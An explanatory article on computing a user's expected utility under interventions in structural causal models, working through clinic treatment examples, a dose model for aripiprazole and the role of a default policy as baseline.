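# Expected utility in structural causal models: how an agent's action changes what a user can expect

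## Causal models, interventions and a user's utility

A structural causal model (SCM) describes mathematically how some variables cause others. It has one equation for each variable, together with random inputs, and it lets us calculate how the other variables would respond if someone forced one of them to a chosen value. Utilities are numbers that represent a person's preferences among outcomes, and expected utility is their average, weighted by the probability of each outcome. We can use the two together when one party's action affects another, as when a doctor treats a patient or a software assistant manages a person's savings. The causal model gives the probability of each outcome after each action, and we combine these probabilities with the affected person's utilities to get the expected utility of each action.

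The treatment of actions comes from Judea Pearl's *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (1994), which built on an older model of mechanisms by Herbert Simon. Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995) rebuilt Pearl's framework using concepts from decision theory. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) then combined a causal model with the utility function of a person on whom an agent acts. Its definition of harm requires both because it compares how well off the person is with how well off they would have been had the agent acted otherwise.

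### The four parts of the model

Richens and colleagues define an SCM by these parts:

- observed variables V_1, …, V_N, such as a treatment and a recovery;
- noise variables ε_1, …, ε_N, one for each observed variable, which stand for the unobserved influences on it (nothing in the model causes them, and they are statistically independent of one another);
- a directed graph without loops, with an arrow into each observed variable from its direct causes, or parents, and from its noise variable;
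- mechanisms f_1, …, f_N, the functions that set each variable from its parents and its noise: v_i := f_i(pa_i, ε_i).

The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side, and solving the equation backwards has no causal meaning. The mechanisms are deterministic, so the values of the noise variables determine the values of all observed variables, and all randomness in the model comes from the noise. The noise variables are assumed to be independent, which would be false if treatment and recovery had a hidden common cause.

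In an example adapted from Richens and colleagues, the two observed variables are treatment (A = 1 if the patient is treated) and recovery (Y = 1 if the patient recovers). The disease kills half of untreated patients. The treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. The noise behind Y has two components: whether the patient is robust, meaning that they would recover untreated, and whether they are resistant to the treatment. Half of all patients are robust and 40 per cent are resistant, and the two traits are independent. Under the mechanism for Y, a patient recovers if they are robust, or if A = 1 and they are not resistant, and dies otherwise. Suppose that the clinic is short of the drug and draws lots, so that the mechanism for A is A := ε_A, where ε_A equals 1 with probability 0.3.

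| Type of patient | Probability | If untreated | If treated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| robust, not resistant | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | recovers | recovers |
| robust, resistant | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | recovers | recovers |
| not robust, not resistant | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | dies | recovers |
| not robust, resistant | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | dies | dies |

The probability of any observed state is the sum of the probabilities of all the noise values that lead to it. Treated patients recover in the first three rows, whose probabilities add up to 0.8, and untreated patients recover in the first two, whose probabilities add up to 0.5. If 30 per cent of patients are treated, the probability that a patient is treated and recovers is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The other three combinations have probabilities 0.06 (treated, dies), 0.35 (untreated, recovers) and 0.35 (untreated, dies). The overall probability of recovery is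 therefore 0.24 + 0.35 = 0.59.

The table also has the form of a decision problem as the statistician Leonard Savage described it in 1954. An act and a state of the world together determine a consequence, and all the uncertainty is about the state. Heckerman and Shachter use this framework to interpret a noise variable as a description of how a variable would respond to each setting of its causes. With two acts and two outcomes, there are at most 2² = 4 response patterns. In the clinic, half of the patients recover either way, 30 per cent recover only if treated and 20 per cent die either way. The fourth pattern, recovery only without treatment, has probability zero. Nobody can observe a patient's pattern directly, because each patient is either treated or not.

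### Interventions

The four joint probabilities do not determine the treatment's effect, because a different clinic could produce the same ones. In that clinic, 59 per cent of patients recover whatever anyone does, and a clerk later marks files "treated" at random, with probability about 0.41 for survivors and about 0.15 for the dead. The share of patients who survive and are marked is again 0.24, and the other three shares also match. No amount of data on A and Y could distinguish the two clinics, but in the second the arrow runs from Y to A, and marking a file does not affect recovery.

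They differ in how they respond to an intervention. The intervention do(A = a) replaces the mechanism of A with the constant a and leaves the other mechanisms and the noise unchanged. In the clinic that draws lots, do(A = 1) replaces A := ε_A with A := 1. The last column of the table then applies to every patient, and 80 per cent recover. Under do(A = 0), 50 per cent recover. In the clerk's clinic, do(A = 1) means marking every file, and the recovery rate stays at 59 per cent.

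Pearl gives the general rule for passing from the old distribution to the new one. States in which A differs from a get probability zero. For the remaining states,

P(v_1, …, v_N | do(A = a)) = P(v_1, …, v_N) / P(a | pa_A),

where pa_A stands for the values of the parents of A. The division removes the factor that the old mechanism of A contributed. In the clinic that draws lots, A has no observed parents, so the probability of recovery under do(A = 1) is 0.24 / 0.3 = 0.8. In the clerk's clinic the parent of A is Y, and the same formula gives 0.24 / 0.41, or about 0.59. The two answers differ because the graphs differ, although the probabilities going in are identical. It also follows that an intervention can change only the descendants of A, the variables that one can reach from A along the arrows.

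Pearl uses a barometer to illustrate the difference between observing a value and setting it. A low reading is a reason to expect a storm, unless somebody produced it by pushing the needle. Ordinary conditioning on "the reading is low" does not distinguish these cases. In an SCM, air pressure drives both the needle and the weather, and pushing the needle replaces only the needle's mechanism. Pearl also had a practical reason for preferring this to a separate probability distribution for each action. The distributions after each of two actions do not determine the distribution after both together, so someone would have to specify every combination in advance. With an SCM, one replaces the mechanisms that the two actions affect and recomputes. When nobody intervenes, Pearl sets the intervention to "idle"; Richens and colleagues write do(∅), the null intervention, which leaves A to follow the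 default policy already in the model.

Heckerman and Shachter object that this definition takes causation for granted when it needs explaining, because one must already know a good deal about causes to tell whether an act is an intervention in Pearl's sense. Suppose that one variable records whether a man considers himself wealthy and another whether he considers himself happy, and that somebody gives him a large sum and tells him it is stolen. If he does not care where money comes from, the gift sets only the first variable. If he does care, the gift also lowers his happiness other than through his wealth, and replacing a single mechanism cannot describe it. They instead define interventions using a simpler question, whether a variable could come out differently if the decision-maker chose differently.

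The objection seems right. If a drug works partly because the patient knows he is taking it, then prescribing the drug and slipping it into his food are different actions, and a model with one variable "drug taken" will get at least one of them wrong. The variable A should therefore describe what the agent actually does.

### Utilities and why their average ranks gambles

The outcome usually remains uncertain after an intervention, so comparing actions means comparing gambles. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and we compare gambles by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. The average is not obviously the right summary, since we could instead compare gambles by their worst or most likely outcomes.

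John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered this in 1947. For example, suppose a patient faces full recovery, survival with a lasting impairment, or death, and we give full recovery utility 1 and death utility 0. The utility of the impairment is then the probability p at which she is indifferent between the impairment for certain and a gamble that gives full recovery with probability p and death otherwise. Exactly one such p exists if her preferences meet certain conditions, as lecture slides from the University of Helsinki show. If p is 0.7, the impairment has utility 0.7.

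An operation offers her a 50 per cent chance of full recovery, a 40 per cent chance of the impairment and a 10 per cent chance of death. She values the impairment as much as a gamble with a 0.7 chance of full recovery and a 0.3 chance of death, so she can replace it with that gamble. The operation is then equivalent to full recovery with probability 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.78, and death otherwise. This probability is also the operation's average utility. A drug with an 80 per cent chance of full recovery and a 20 per cent chance of death has an average utility of 0.80, so she should slightly prefer the drug, even though it is twice as likely to kill her. If that seems wrong to her, 0.7 was too low a utility for the impairment.

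The swap is the key step in the argument, and it requires the independence axiom. According to lecture notes at MIT OpenCourseWare, this axiom holds that mixing each of two gambles with a third, in the same proportion, does not change a person's preference between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, which suits an SCM because the model provides them. Savage instead derived both the probabilities and the utilities from a person's preferences among acts.

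Expected utility is an average of utilities, which need not be proportional to money or years of life. Someone who chooses a certain $50 over an even chance of $100 or nothing can still be maximizing expected utility, if $50 is worth more than half as much to her as $100.

The choice of 0 for death and 1 for full recovery was a convention. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes every average in the same way and so preserves the ranking. If we multiply by 10 and subtract 5, the drug still ranks first, with 3.0 to the operation's 2.8. But the gap between them has grown from 0.02 to 0.2, so the size of a gap is meaningful only relative to a chosen unit. Changing the sign of the utilities, or adding a different constant for each action, can reorder the actions.

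### Action, context and outcome

For an agent who acts once, Richens and colleagues divide the observed variables into three groups. A is the agent's action. The outcome Y consists of A's descendants, which the action can influence, and the context X consists of the remaining variables. In the clinic, X might include the patient's age and medical history, and Y the recovery, the side effects and the bill. An intervention on A changes only A's descendants, so X keeps the same value whatever the agent does.

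Heckerman and Shachter make nearly the same distinction using the terms "responsive" and "unresponsive", and two of their examples help prevent the mistake of treating a quantity before a decision and the same quantity after it as one variable. When a cook decides whether to add an egg to an omelet, the cook can observe only the earlier number of eggs in the bowl before choosing, and the choice affects only the later number. Similarly, blood pressure is context when a nurse measures it before the treatment and an outcome a week later.

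The other example is a bet on a fair coin. Whether the gambler bets on heads or tails, the probability of winning is one half, so the bet and the win are statistically independent. Winning is still an outcome of the bet, because on any particular toss the other bet would have changed whether the gambler won. The division into X and Y therefore depends on what the action can affect in a single case, and sorting the variables by correlation could put the win in the wrong group.

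### Whose utility counts

The user is the person whose utility enters the calculation, and the agent is whoever or whatever chooses the action. Richens and colleagues write the user's utility as U(a, x, y), a function of the action a, the context x and the outcome y. Often only the outcome matters. If a patient cares only about survival, for example, U equals y. But she may also prefer tablets to equally effective injections, which makes U depend on a. U can also depend on x, since a hand tremor is worse for a surgeon than for a teacher.

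In textbook decision theory, the person who chooses an action is also the person whose utility is calculated. Separating the two lets the same calculation cover an agent who wants something else, or who is "entirely unaware of the user's preferences", as Richens and colleagues put it. A doctor may choose a drug because it cures, and an insurer may choose the same drug because it is cheap. If the context and all downstream mechanisms are the same, the patient's expected utility after do(A = a) is the same in both cases. The agent's motives affect which action it picks, but once the action is fixed, they don't affect the user's expected utility. The calculation also works when A is a natural event that no one chose.

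The probabilities come from the causal model, and the user need not share them. A patient who wrongly believes that a drug is useless still has a high expected utility after taking it, if the model is right and the drug works. Expected utility measures how good the user's prospects are by her own preferences, though she may be mistaken about those prospects.

Richens and colleagues set aside the case in which the agent's action changes the utility function itself. If an assistant talks its user out of caring about privacy, the result could be evaluated with the user's utility function from before the conversation or the one from after it. Each function has its own arbitrary unit and zero point, so one cannot subtract a score on the first from a score on the second without a way to match the scales. This restriction matters little for a drug, but it may matter a great deal for a system that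 talks to the user all day.

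## Computing the user's expected utility after an action

If the user's utility function stays fixed, her expected utility in context x after the agent sets the action to a is

E[U_a | x] = Σ_y P(y_a | x) U(a, x, y).

As before, a is the action, x is the context and U is the user's utility function. The sum runs over the possible outcomes y, and one value of y may describe several variables. P(y_a | x) is the probability of outcome y in context x under do(A = a), where the subscript a marks the intervention. Richens and colleagues write an integral instead of a sum to allow for continuous outcomes.

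The action appears twice on the right-hand side. It changes how probable each outcome is, and it may also change how much the user likes a given outcome.

### The procedure

The SCM supplies the probabilities P(y_a | x), and one can do the whole calculation by going through the noise states:

1. Fix the context by giving every variable in X its value in x.
2. Replace the mechanism of A with the constant a.
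3. List every possible state of the noise behind the outcome variables, with its probability.
4. For each noise state, run the remaining mechanisms in causal order, so that each variable gets its value after its parents have theirs.
5. Compute the user's utility for the result, multiply it by the probability of the noise state, and add up the products.

In symbols, this is

E[U_a | x] = Σ_ε P(ε) U(a, x, Y_a(x, ε)),

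where Y_a(x, ε) is the outcome that the mechanisms produce from a, x and the noise state ε. It gives the same number as the formula above. P(y_a | x) is just the total probability of the noise states that lead to y, so the two sums differ only in whether we group those states together before adding.

The weights are P(ε) rather than P(ε | x) because the noise variables are independent and the noise behind the outcomes does not affect the context. Learning a patient's age therefore gives us no information about that noise. If a hidden factor influenced both her medical history and her chance of recovery, her history would be evidence about that factor, and we would have to revise the weights.

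Another mistake is to fix too much in the first step. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, an analyst who holds next week's blood pressure at its present value while varying whether the patient takes the drug will conclude that the drug has no effect on strokes.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues' full example adds a second drug to the clinic described earlier. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent of patients and kills the other 20 per cent through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. The action A can now be 0 (no treatment), 1 or 2. The noise affecting recovery now has three independent components: whether the patient is robust (probability 0.5), whether they are resistant to treatment 1 (0.4), and whether they are allergic to treatment 2 (0.2).

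The mechanism for Y keeps its old rules for A = 0 (robust patients recover) and A = 1 (patients recover if they are robust or not resistant). For A = 2, patients recover if they are not allergic.

Three traits with two values each give eight noise states. In the table, 1 means that the patient recovers and 0 that she dies.

| Robust | Resistant | Allergic | Probability | A = 0 | A = 1 | A = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
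| yes | no | no | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| no | no | no | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| no | no | yes | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| no | yes | no | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

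Suppose the patient cares only about survival, so U = y. Her expected utility is then the total probability of the rows of the table in which she recovers. This is still 0.5 without treatment and 0.8 under treatment 1, which fails only for patients who are resistant and not robust. Under treatment 2 it is 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.8.

No context variable in the model influences recovery, so these scores hold for every x. The two treatments have equal scores, although they save different patients. This difference matters for harm but does not affect the averages.

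### Utility that depends on the action itself

The tie depends on the assumption that the patient cares only about survival. Suppose instead that each treatment is also unpleasant, and that we subtract a burden c(a) whether or not she survives, so that U(a, y) = y − c(a). If c(0) = 0, c(1) = 0.05 and c(2) = 0.10, the expected utilities are 0.5 untreated, 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 under treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.10 = 0.70 under treatment 2.

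The burdens are in the same unit as the utility of survival. Surviving after treatment 1 has utility 0.95, so the patient is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble in which she goes untreated and survives with probability 0.95. Dying after treatment 1 has utility −0.05, which is worse than dying without it. If the burden counted only when the patient survived, the scores would be 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 and 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72. The ranking is the same here but could change in other cases, so one should ask the patient whether the burden matters to her even if she dies.

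*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) uses the same additive form, with a loss (a negative utility) for the outcome plus a cost for the treatment. It also applies this form to a judge who can release an arrestee, impose supervision or order detention. The judge balances the social cost of crime against the costs of supervision and detention, which fall at least partly on the arrestee. If the arrestee is the user, only his own share of these costs belongs in U. Likewise, the price of a drug belongs in the patient's utility function only if she pays it or otherwise minds it.

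If utility depends directly on the action a, expected utility can differ between actions even when a has no effect on the outcome. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. The loss is 1 if the person gets wet and 0 otherwise, and the umbrella presumably has no effect on whether it rains. If the chance of rain is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.3 without the umbrella and 0 with it, and the whole difference comes from the loss function. Dawid doubts that such a problem is properly one of causality, and assumes for the rest of the paper that the loss depends only on the outcome.

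We can often satisfy his restriction by adding outcomes to the model. If we add "gets wet" as an outcome that depends on the rain and the umbrella, the utility function no longer needs to include the umbrella. In the clinic, we could add "days of nausea" and let each treatment influence it. Putting a in U is often a shortcut that saves us from modelling these extra outcomes, but it makes double counting easy. If the model already includes nausea as an outcome with its own disutility, and c(a) also includes the patient's dislike of nausea, the calculation subtracts the same thing twice. Some people also care about the action itself. A patient who objects to blood transfusions on religious grounds minds the transfusion whatever happens afterwards, so her utility function needs the direct term.

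A large enough burden makes the outcome probabilities irrelevant. If the burden of treatment 1 were above 1, surviving with it would be worse for the patient than dying without it, so it would score below no treatment at any survival rate. Richens and colleagues call a utility function outcome dependent when the ranges of utility under different actions overlap. If the ranges didn't overlap, we could rank the actions without knowing anything about their effects.

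### What the calculation needs

To compute the expected utilities, we don't need the full table of noise states. We need only the distribution of outcomes under each action, which in the clinic means three survival rates. Dawid writes that solving any decision problem, whatever the loss function, "will only require knowledge of the collection" of outcome distributions, one for each action.

In particular, we do not need to know how one patient's outcomes under different actions are related. To see this, suppose that the allergy occurs only in patients who are not robust, and that 40 per cent of them have it, whether or not they are resistant. The overall rate is still 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so treatment 2 still saves 80 per cent of patients, and nothing changes for the other two actions. The share of patients who would recover both untreated and under treatment 2 rises from 0.4 to 0.5, but every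 expected utility is the same as before. (The change does not break the rule that noise variables are independent, because all three traits are components of the single noise variable behind Y.)

For this reason, Dawid thinks that choosing an action does not require splitting the outcome into one variable for each treatment. He also objects to calling these distributions "counterfactual" and prefers "hypothetical", because "what would happen under treatment 1" contradicts no known fact before the patient is treated.

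The restriction arises because U takes only one outcome as an input. Koch and Imai contrast losses of this form with counterfactual losses, which can depend on what would have happened under every available action. The classic example is regret, which is the best outcome that any action would have produced minus the outcome of the action taken. In the original clinic, 96 per cent of patients would survive under at least one of the three actions, so the average regret under treatment 1 is 0.96 − 0.8 = 0.16. If only patients who are not robust can be allergic, the 96 per cent becomes 92 per cent and the average regret falls to 0.12, although all three survival rates are unchanged. U(a, x, y) therefore cannot represent the preferences of a patient whose well-being depends on regret.

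Even so, regret would not change the ranking of the treatments. The "best outcome" part is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it cancels when we compare two actions. In both versions of the clinic, untreated patients have 0.30 more regret than treated ones. Koch and Imai generalize this result. Suppose the loss is a sum of terms that each involve only one of a patient's outcomes, plus a term that does not depend on the action. Then, with suitable data, we can learn how average loss differs between actions without knowing how the patient's outcomes are related. They prove that no other form of loss allows this in general.

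The modest requirement matters in practice because nobody can give the same patient all three options and observe the results. A trial that randomly assigns patients to the three options can estimate the survival rates from three separate groups. Records of ordinary practice are less reliable, since the patients who received a drug may differ from those who did not. If we know the survival rates, we don't need the mechanism for Y. The mechanism is useful when we have no direct data on an action and must predict its effects from what we know about the parts of the system.

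When y describes several variables, we may need to know their joint distribution under the action. Suppose that a patient values a year of life at 1 if she is well and at 0 if she is in pain. A drug gives half of patients two more years of life and the other half none, and it leaves half of patients in pain. The drug adds an average of one year without pain if the patients in pain are those who gain no time, but adds none if they are those who live longer. We cannot tell which is true from the separate rates of survival and pain. Those rates would be enough if her utility were the sum of one term for survival and another for pain.

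### Averaging over contexts

The agent may have to act without observing the context, or we may want a single score for a whole population. We then average the context-specific scores, weighted by how common each context is:

E[U_a] = Σ_x P(x) E[U_a | x].

Suppose that half of the clinic's patients are younger and half are older, and that 70 per cent of the younger ones and 30 per cent of the older ones are robust. Resistance and allergy are equally common in both groups. Robustness now depends partly on age, so the mechanism for Y takes age as an input. One way to write it is to draw a noise value uniformly between 0 and 1, and to count a patient as robust if the value is below 0.7 (for younger patients) or 0.3 (for older ones). With the burdens included, the expected utilities are:

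| Action | Younger | Older | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no treatment | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| treatment 1 | 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.83 | 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.67 | 0.75 |
| treatment 2 | 0.8 − 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.8 − 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.70 |

The averages are the same as before, but the ranking reverses for older patients, for whom treatment 2 is better. The averages also depend on who comes to the clinic. If more than about 81 per cent of patients were older, the average for treatment 1 would fall below 0.70.

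The weights P(x) are the same for every action, because the action cannot change the context. If we scored each treatment using the ages of the patients who received it, a treatment that doctors mostly gave to younger patients would look better than it is. Koch and Imai average over contexts in the same way but also allow the action to vary with x, so each context contributes the score of the action the decision rule assigns to it.

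### Continuous outcomes and simulation

Listing every noise state quickly becomes impractical. Thirty yes-or-no traits have over a billion combinations, and a continuous noise variable has infinitely many values. Simulation uses a random sample instead. For each draw, we take a noise state from its distribution, run the mechanisms with A set to a, and record the user's utility. The average over N draws estimates E[U_a | x]. Its typical error is the standard deviation of the utility divided by √N, so halving the error takes four times as many draws.

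Richens and colleagues use a continuous model for the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with parameters from an earlier meta-analysis of randomized trials. The outcome y is the improvement on a standard scale of symptoms, and a is the dose in milligrams per day:

y = θ_1 a + θ_2 f(a) + ε_0.

Here f is a smooth curve that equals a³/900 for doses up to 10 mg and (a³ − 1.5(a − 10)³)/900 for doses between 10 and 30 mg. The coefficients are normally distributed, θ_1 with mean 0.937 and variance 0.03, and θ_2 with mean −1.156 and variance 0.10. The remaining noise ε_0 has mean zero.

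If U = y, we do not need to simulate. The noise enters the equation linearly, so we can replace each random term with its mean, which gives an expected utility of 8.09 at 10 mg, 9.96 at 15 mg, 10.39 at 20 mg and 8.84 at 30 mg. Expected utility is highest at about 19.3 mg, the dose that Richens and colleagues report.

This shortcut fails when utility is not linear in the outcome. Suppose the patient cares only about returning to work, which requires an improvement of at least 10 points, so U = 1 if y is at least 10 and U = 0 otherwise. Applying U to the average improvement gives 1 for 20 mg and 0 for 15 mg. But the improvement varies around its average, and her expected utility is the probability that it reaches 10 points. If we ignore ε_0, that probability is about 0.54 at 20 mg and 0.49 at 15 mg. A simulation avoids this error because it computes the utility of each simulated outcome before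 averaging.

It also helps to use the same noise draws for every action. With U = y, the difference in expected utility between 20 mg and 15 mg is 0.43. If we use 1,000 separate draws for each dose, the typical error in the estimated difference is about 0.16, even without ε_0. If both doses share the same 1,000 draws of θ_1 and θ_2, the error falls to about 0.05 because much of the random variation cancels, and ε_0 cancels completely. We can share draws because the expected utilities do not depend on how outcomes under different doses are related.

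Rare disasters are harder to handle by simulation. Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an outcome with utility −10,000, which lowers its expected utility by 1. A simulation with 1,000 draws has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the disaster, and its output would not show that anything was missing. If the disaster occurs in one draw, the estimate will be too low by about 9. When the model includes outcomes like this, it is better to calculate their contribution separately and simulate the rest.

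## The default policy as the null intervention

The patient's expected utility after treatment 1 is 0.8, but how much of that is due to the agent depends on what would have happened otherwise. If nobody else would have treated her, the agent raised her chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.8, but if she would have received the same drug anyway, the agent made no difference. To measure an action's effect, we therefore need a baseline to subtract, which the April 2022 version of *Counterfactual harm* takes from the causal model itself.

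### A mechanism that keeps running

The action's mechanism, A := f_A(x, ε_A), gives each action a probability in each context, and these probabilities P(a | x) are the default policy. This policy might be a hospital's routine, the habits of the doctor on duty or the patient's own choices. In the clinic that was short of the drug, it was a lottery that gave the drug to 30 per cent of patients.

Richens and colleagues place the agent outside this arrangement. If the agent acts, do(A = a) overrides the default policy. If it does not, the null intervention do(∅) leaves the policy running. To find the user's expected utility under the default, we use the same procedure as for an action, except that we keep the mechanism of A and include ε_A among the noise variables. The result is

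E[U | x] = Σ_a Σ_y P(a, y | x) U(a, x, y).

The sum now runs over actions as well as outcomes, because under the default the action is uncertain too.

We can rewrite this in terms of quantities that we already have. By the ordinary rules of probability, P(a, y | x) = P(a | x) P(y | a, x). The noise variables are independent, so ε_A tells us nothing about how a patient will respond to treatment. Patients in context x who happen to get action a under the default therefore do as well, on average, as patients in the same context who get a by intervention, which means that P(y | a, x) = P(y_a | x). Substituting this into the sum gives

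E[U | x] = Σ_a P(a | x) E[U_a | x].

The expected utility under the default is thus the average of the expected utilities of the separate actions, weighted by how often each occurs. (This step fails if the default depends on information about the patient that is missing from x and bears on her recovery.)

The change that an action makes is E[U_a | x] − E[U | x]. Using the weighted average, we can write it as

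E[U_a | x] − E[U | x] = Σ_a′ P(a′ | x) (E[U_a | x] − E[U_a′ | x]),

where a′ runs over the actions that might occur by default. The term with a′ = a is zero. An agent who gives treatment 1 makes no difference to the patients who would have received it anyway, and the whole change comes from the others.

### Three defaults for the clinic

Suppose that, by default, half of the patients get treatment 1 and the other half get nothing, and that patients care only about survival. Then E[U] = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

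If the agent gives treatment 1 to everyone, expected utility rises to 0.8, so do(treatment 1) adds 0.15. Withholding treatment from everyone lowers it by 0.15. The next table shows the same calculation with two other defaults.

| Default policy | E[U] | Change from do(no treatment) | Change from do(treatment 1) | Change from do(treatment 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nobody gets treatment | 0.50 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
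| half get treatment 1 | 0.65 | −0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| everyone gets treatment 1 | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, each treatment scores 0.30 more than no treatment. A different default shifts all three changes by the same amount, so it cannot alter the ranking of the actions for a given patient. It can alter the sign of a change, as with Treatment 1, which is an improvement in the first two rows and makes no difference in the third.

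The default can also affect comparisons between patients. With the burdens of treatment included, the expected utilities were 0.70 for younger patients and 0.30 for older ones without treatment, and 0.83 and 0.67 under treatment 1. Suppose a visiting doctor can give treatment 1 to only one group. If nobody else would treat either group, the doctor adds 0.37 per patient by treating the older group and 0.13 by treating the younger. But if the clinic already gives treatment 1 to all its older patients, the doctor adds nothing by treating them, and the younger group is the better choice. The default therefore has to be accurate for each group when it is used to decide where to direct effort.

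Replacing a random default with its average action can change the expected utility. In the model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, the average improvement was 8.09 points at 10 mg, 9.96 at 15 mg and 10.39 at 20 mg. If half of patients take 10 mg by default and half take 20 mg, the average dose is 15 mg but the average improvement is 9.24. Setting everyone's dose to 15 mg would add 0.72 points without changing the amount of drug the clinic uses. An analyst who modelled the default as a fixed dose of 15 mg would miss this gain.

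### Not acting and doing nothing

Richens and colleagues warn that "the agent does not act" differs from "the agent does nothing". In their framework, doing nothing is an action, which in the clinic means withholding treatment, do(A = 0). Not acting is the null intervention, do(∅), which leaves the default policy in place, so the patient may well still receive a drug. When half of patients get treatment 1 by default, her expected utility is 0.65 if the agent does not act and 0.5 if it does nothing.

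Leaving a variable alone is easy to confuse with setting it to "none", because "doing nothing" can describe either. Heckerman and Shachter write that Pearl's "idle" setting "corresponds to the action of doing nothing", meaning that nobody interferes with the variable. If the variable is a treatment whose possible values include "none", a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that the patient goes untreated.

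The same problem arises in another of Richens and colleagues' examples, in which Alice has invested $80 in the stock market and expects an average return of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. Cancelling costs Alice $20 on average compared with leaving the investment alone, even though it may look like the cautious way to stay out of her affairs. The baseline here is to multiply the investment by 1, which is one of the assistant's own options, so in this case the assistant can produce the default result by a deliberate action.

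A fixed action can reproduce the default policy whenever the default is itself a single fixed action. If the default is a lottery, no fixed action reproduces it for every patient, even when one has the same average. To leave things as they are, an agent must then either not intervene or run a lottery with the same odds.

### The default action in the published version

The published version of the paper replaces do(∅) with a default action ā. In this report's notation, the change in expected utility becomes E[U_a | x] − E[U_ā | x]. In the clinic example, ā is no treatment, so each treatment adds 0.30, as in the first row of the table above.

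The two forms agree if the default policy always selects ā, since the weighted average then has only one term. The April version already treats this as a special case. In its study of aripiprazole, the default is P(A = 0) = 1, so every patient gets a dose of zero. The default action may also depend on the context. A guideline that prescribes treatment 2 to older patients and treatment 1 to younger ones is deterministic, because a patient's age determines the treatment.

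A random default does not fit this form, and for such cases the published version uses soft interventions. A soft intervention replaces the mechanism of A with another rule instead of a constant. If the new rule selects action a′ with probability π(a′ | x), using fresh random noise, the user's expected utility is

Σ_a′ π(a′ | x) E[U_a′ | x].

For example, an intervention might raise the share of patients who win the treatment lottery from 30 to 50 per cent, which would raise expected utility from 0.59 to 0.65. If π is the same as the existing policy P, the sum equals E[U | x], again provided that P does not use outside information about the patient. A soft intervention with P's own probabilities then has the same effect, on average, as no intervention.

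The versions differ in where they store the baseline. In the April version it is part of the model, so changing the baseline means changing the mechanism of A. This is awkward when the same model also has to describe data. Suppose half of a clinic's patients get a drug (A = 1) and we want to know how much it helps compared with no treatment (A = 0). Setting P(A = 0) = 1 gives the right comparison, but the model then implies that nobody at the clinic ever gets the drug, which contradicts the clinic's records. P(y | A = 1) is also undefined, because A = 1 has probability zero. The probabilities under do(A = 1) are still well defined, since they depend on the mechanism of Y and not on how often A equals 1.

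In the published version, the analyst can change ā to suit the question while the mechanism of A still describes the clinic. This seems better for anyone who needs several baselines. The null intervention has an advantage when the question is how much difference the agent's involvement makes, because the baseline is what would happen without the agent. We can estimate how often each action occurs under that baseline by observing a period in which the agent is absent.

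In either form, the default is a rule for choosing actions, so we must recompute the baseline utility when the world changes. If a milder strain of the disease killed only 30 per cent of untreated patients, treatment 1 would raise survival to 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 88 per cent. A default that treats half of patients would then have an expected utility of 0.79, and do(treatment 1) would add only 0.09. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern instead compare the outcome with a default level of utility. Richens and colleagues discuss this rival definition in an appendix.

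### The idle regime and the zero setting

Other researchers use the same device for different purposes. The statistician Philip Dawid introduces a variable F that indicates which regime is in force. In the notation used here, F = a means that somebody sets the action to a. F = ∅ is the "idle" regime, in which we merely observe the action, which may take any value (*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, 2021). F has no probability distribution, because it records a decision and not a chance event. Dawid drew it as an extra node in a causal graph in *Influence diagrams for causal modelling and inference* (2002). *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024) compares the various kinds of causal graph and suggests that this kind is the cleanest. Dawid credits Pearl with pioneering explicit intervention variables in 1993, and is puzzled that Pearl "seems largely to have abandoned" them soon afterwards.

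Dawid also separates the treatment for which a patient is selected from the treatment that she gets. If we write A* for the first and A for the second, then

- A = a if the regime is F = a;
- A = A* if the regime is F = ∅.

The selection comes before anyone applies a treatment, so A* has the same distribution in every regime. A patient may be selected for the drug and then be prevented from taking it, so that A* = 1 and A = 0. An SCM contains the same distinction, although it is hard to see in the notation. After do(A = 0), f_A(x, ε_A) still gives the action this patient would have received under the default policy, but A is 0 whatever that action is.

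To connect the regimes, Dawid assumes what he calls distributional consistency. Under this assumption, patients selected for treatment 1 have the same distribution of outcomes whether they receive it in the idle regime or because somebody intervened. In an SCM this follows from the definition of an intervention, since replacing a mechanism with the value it would have produced anyway changes nothing downstream. In practice the assumption can fail if the intervention has effects of its own, as when a patient under a court order skips doses she would have taken on her doctor's advice.

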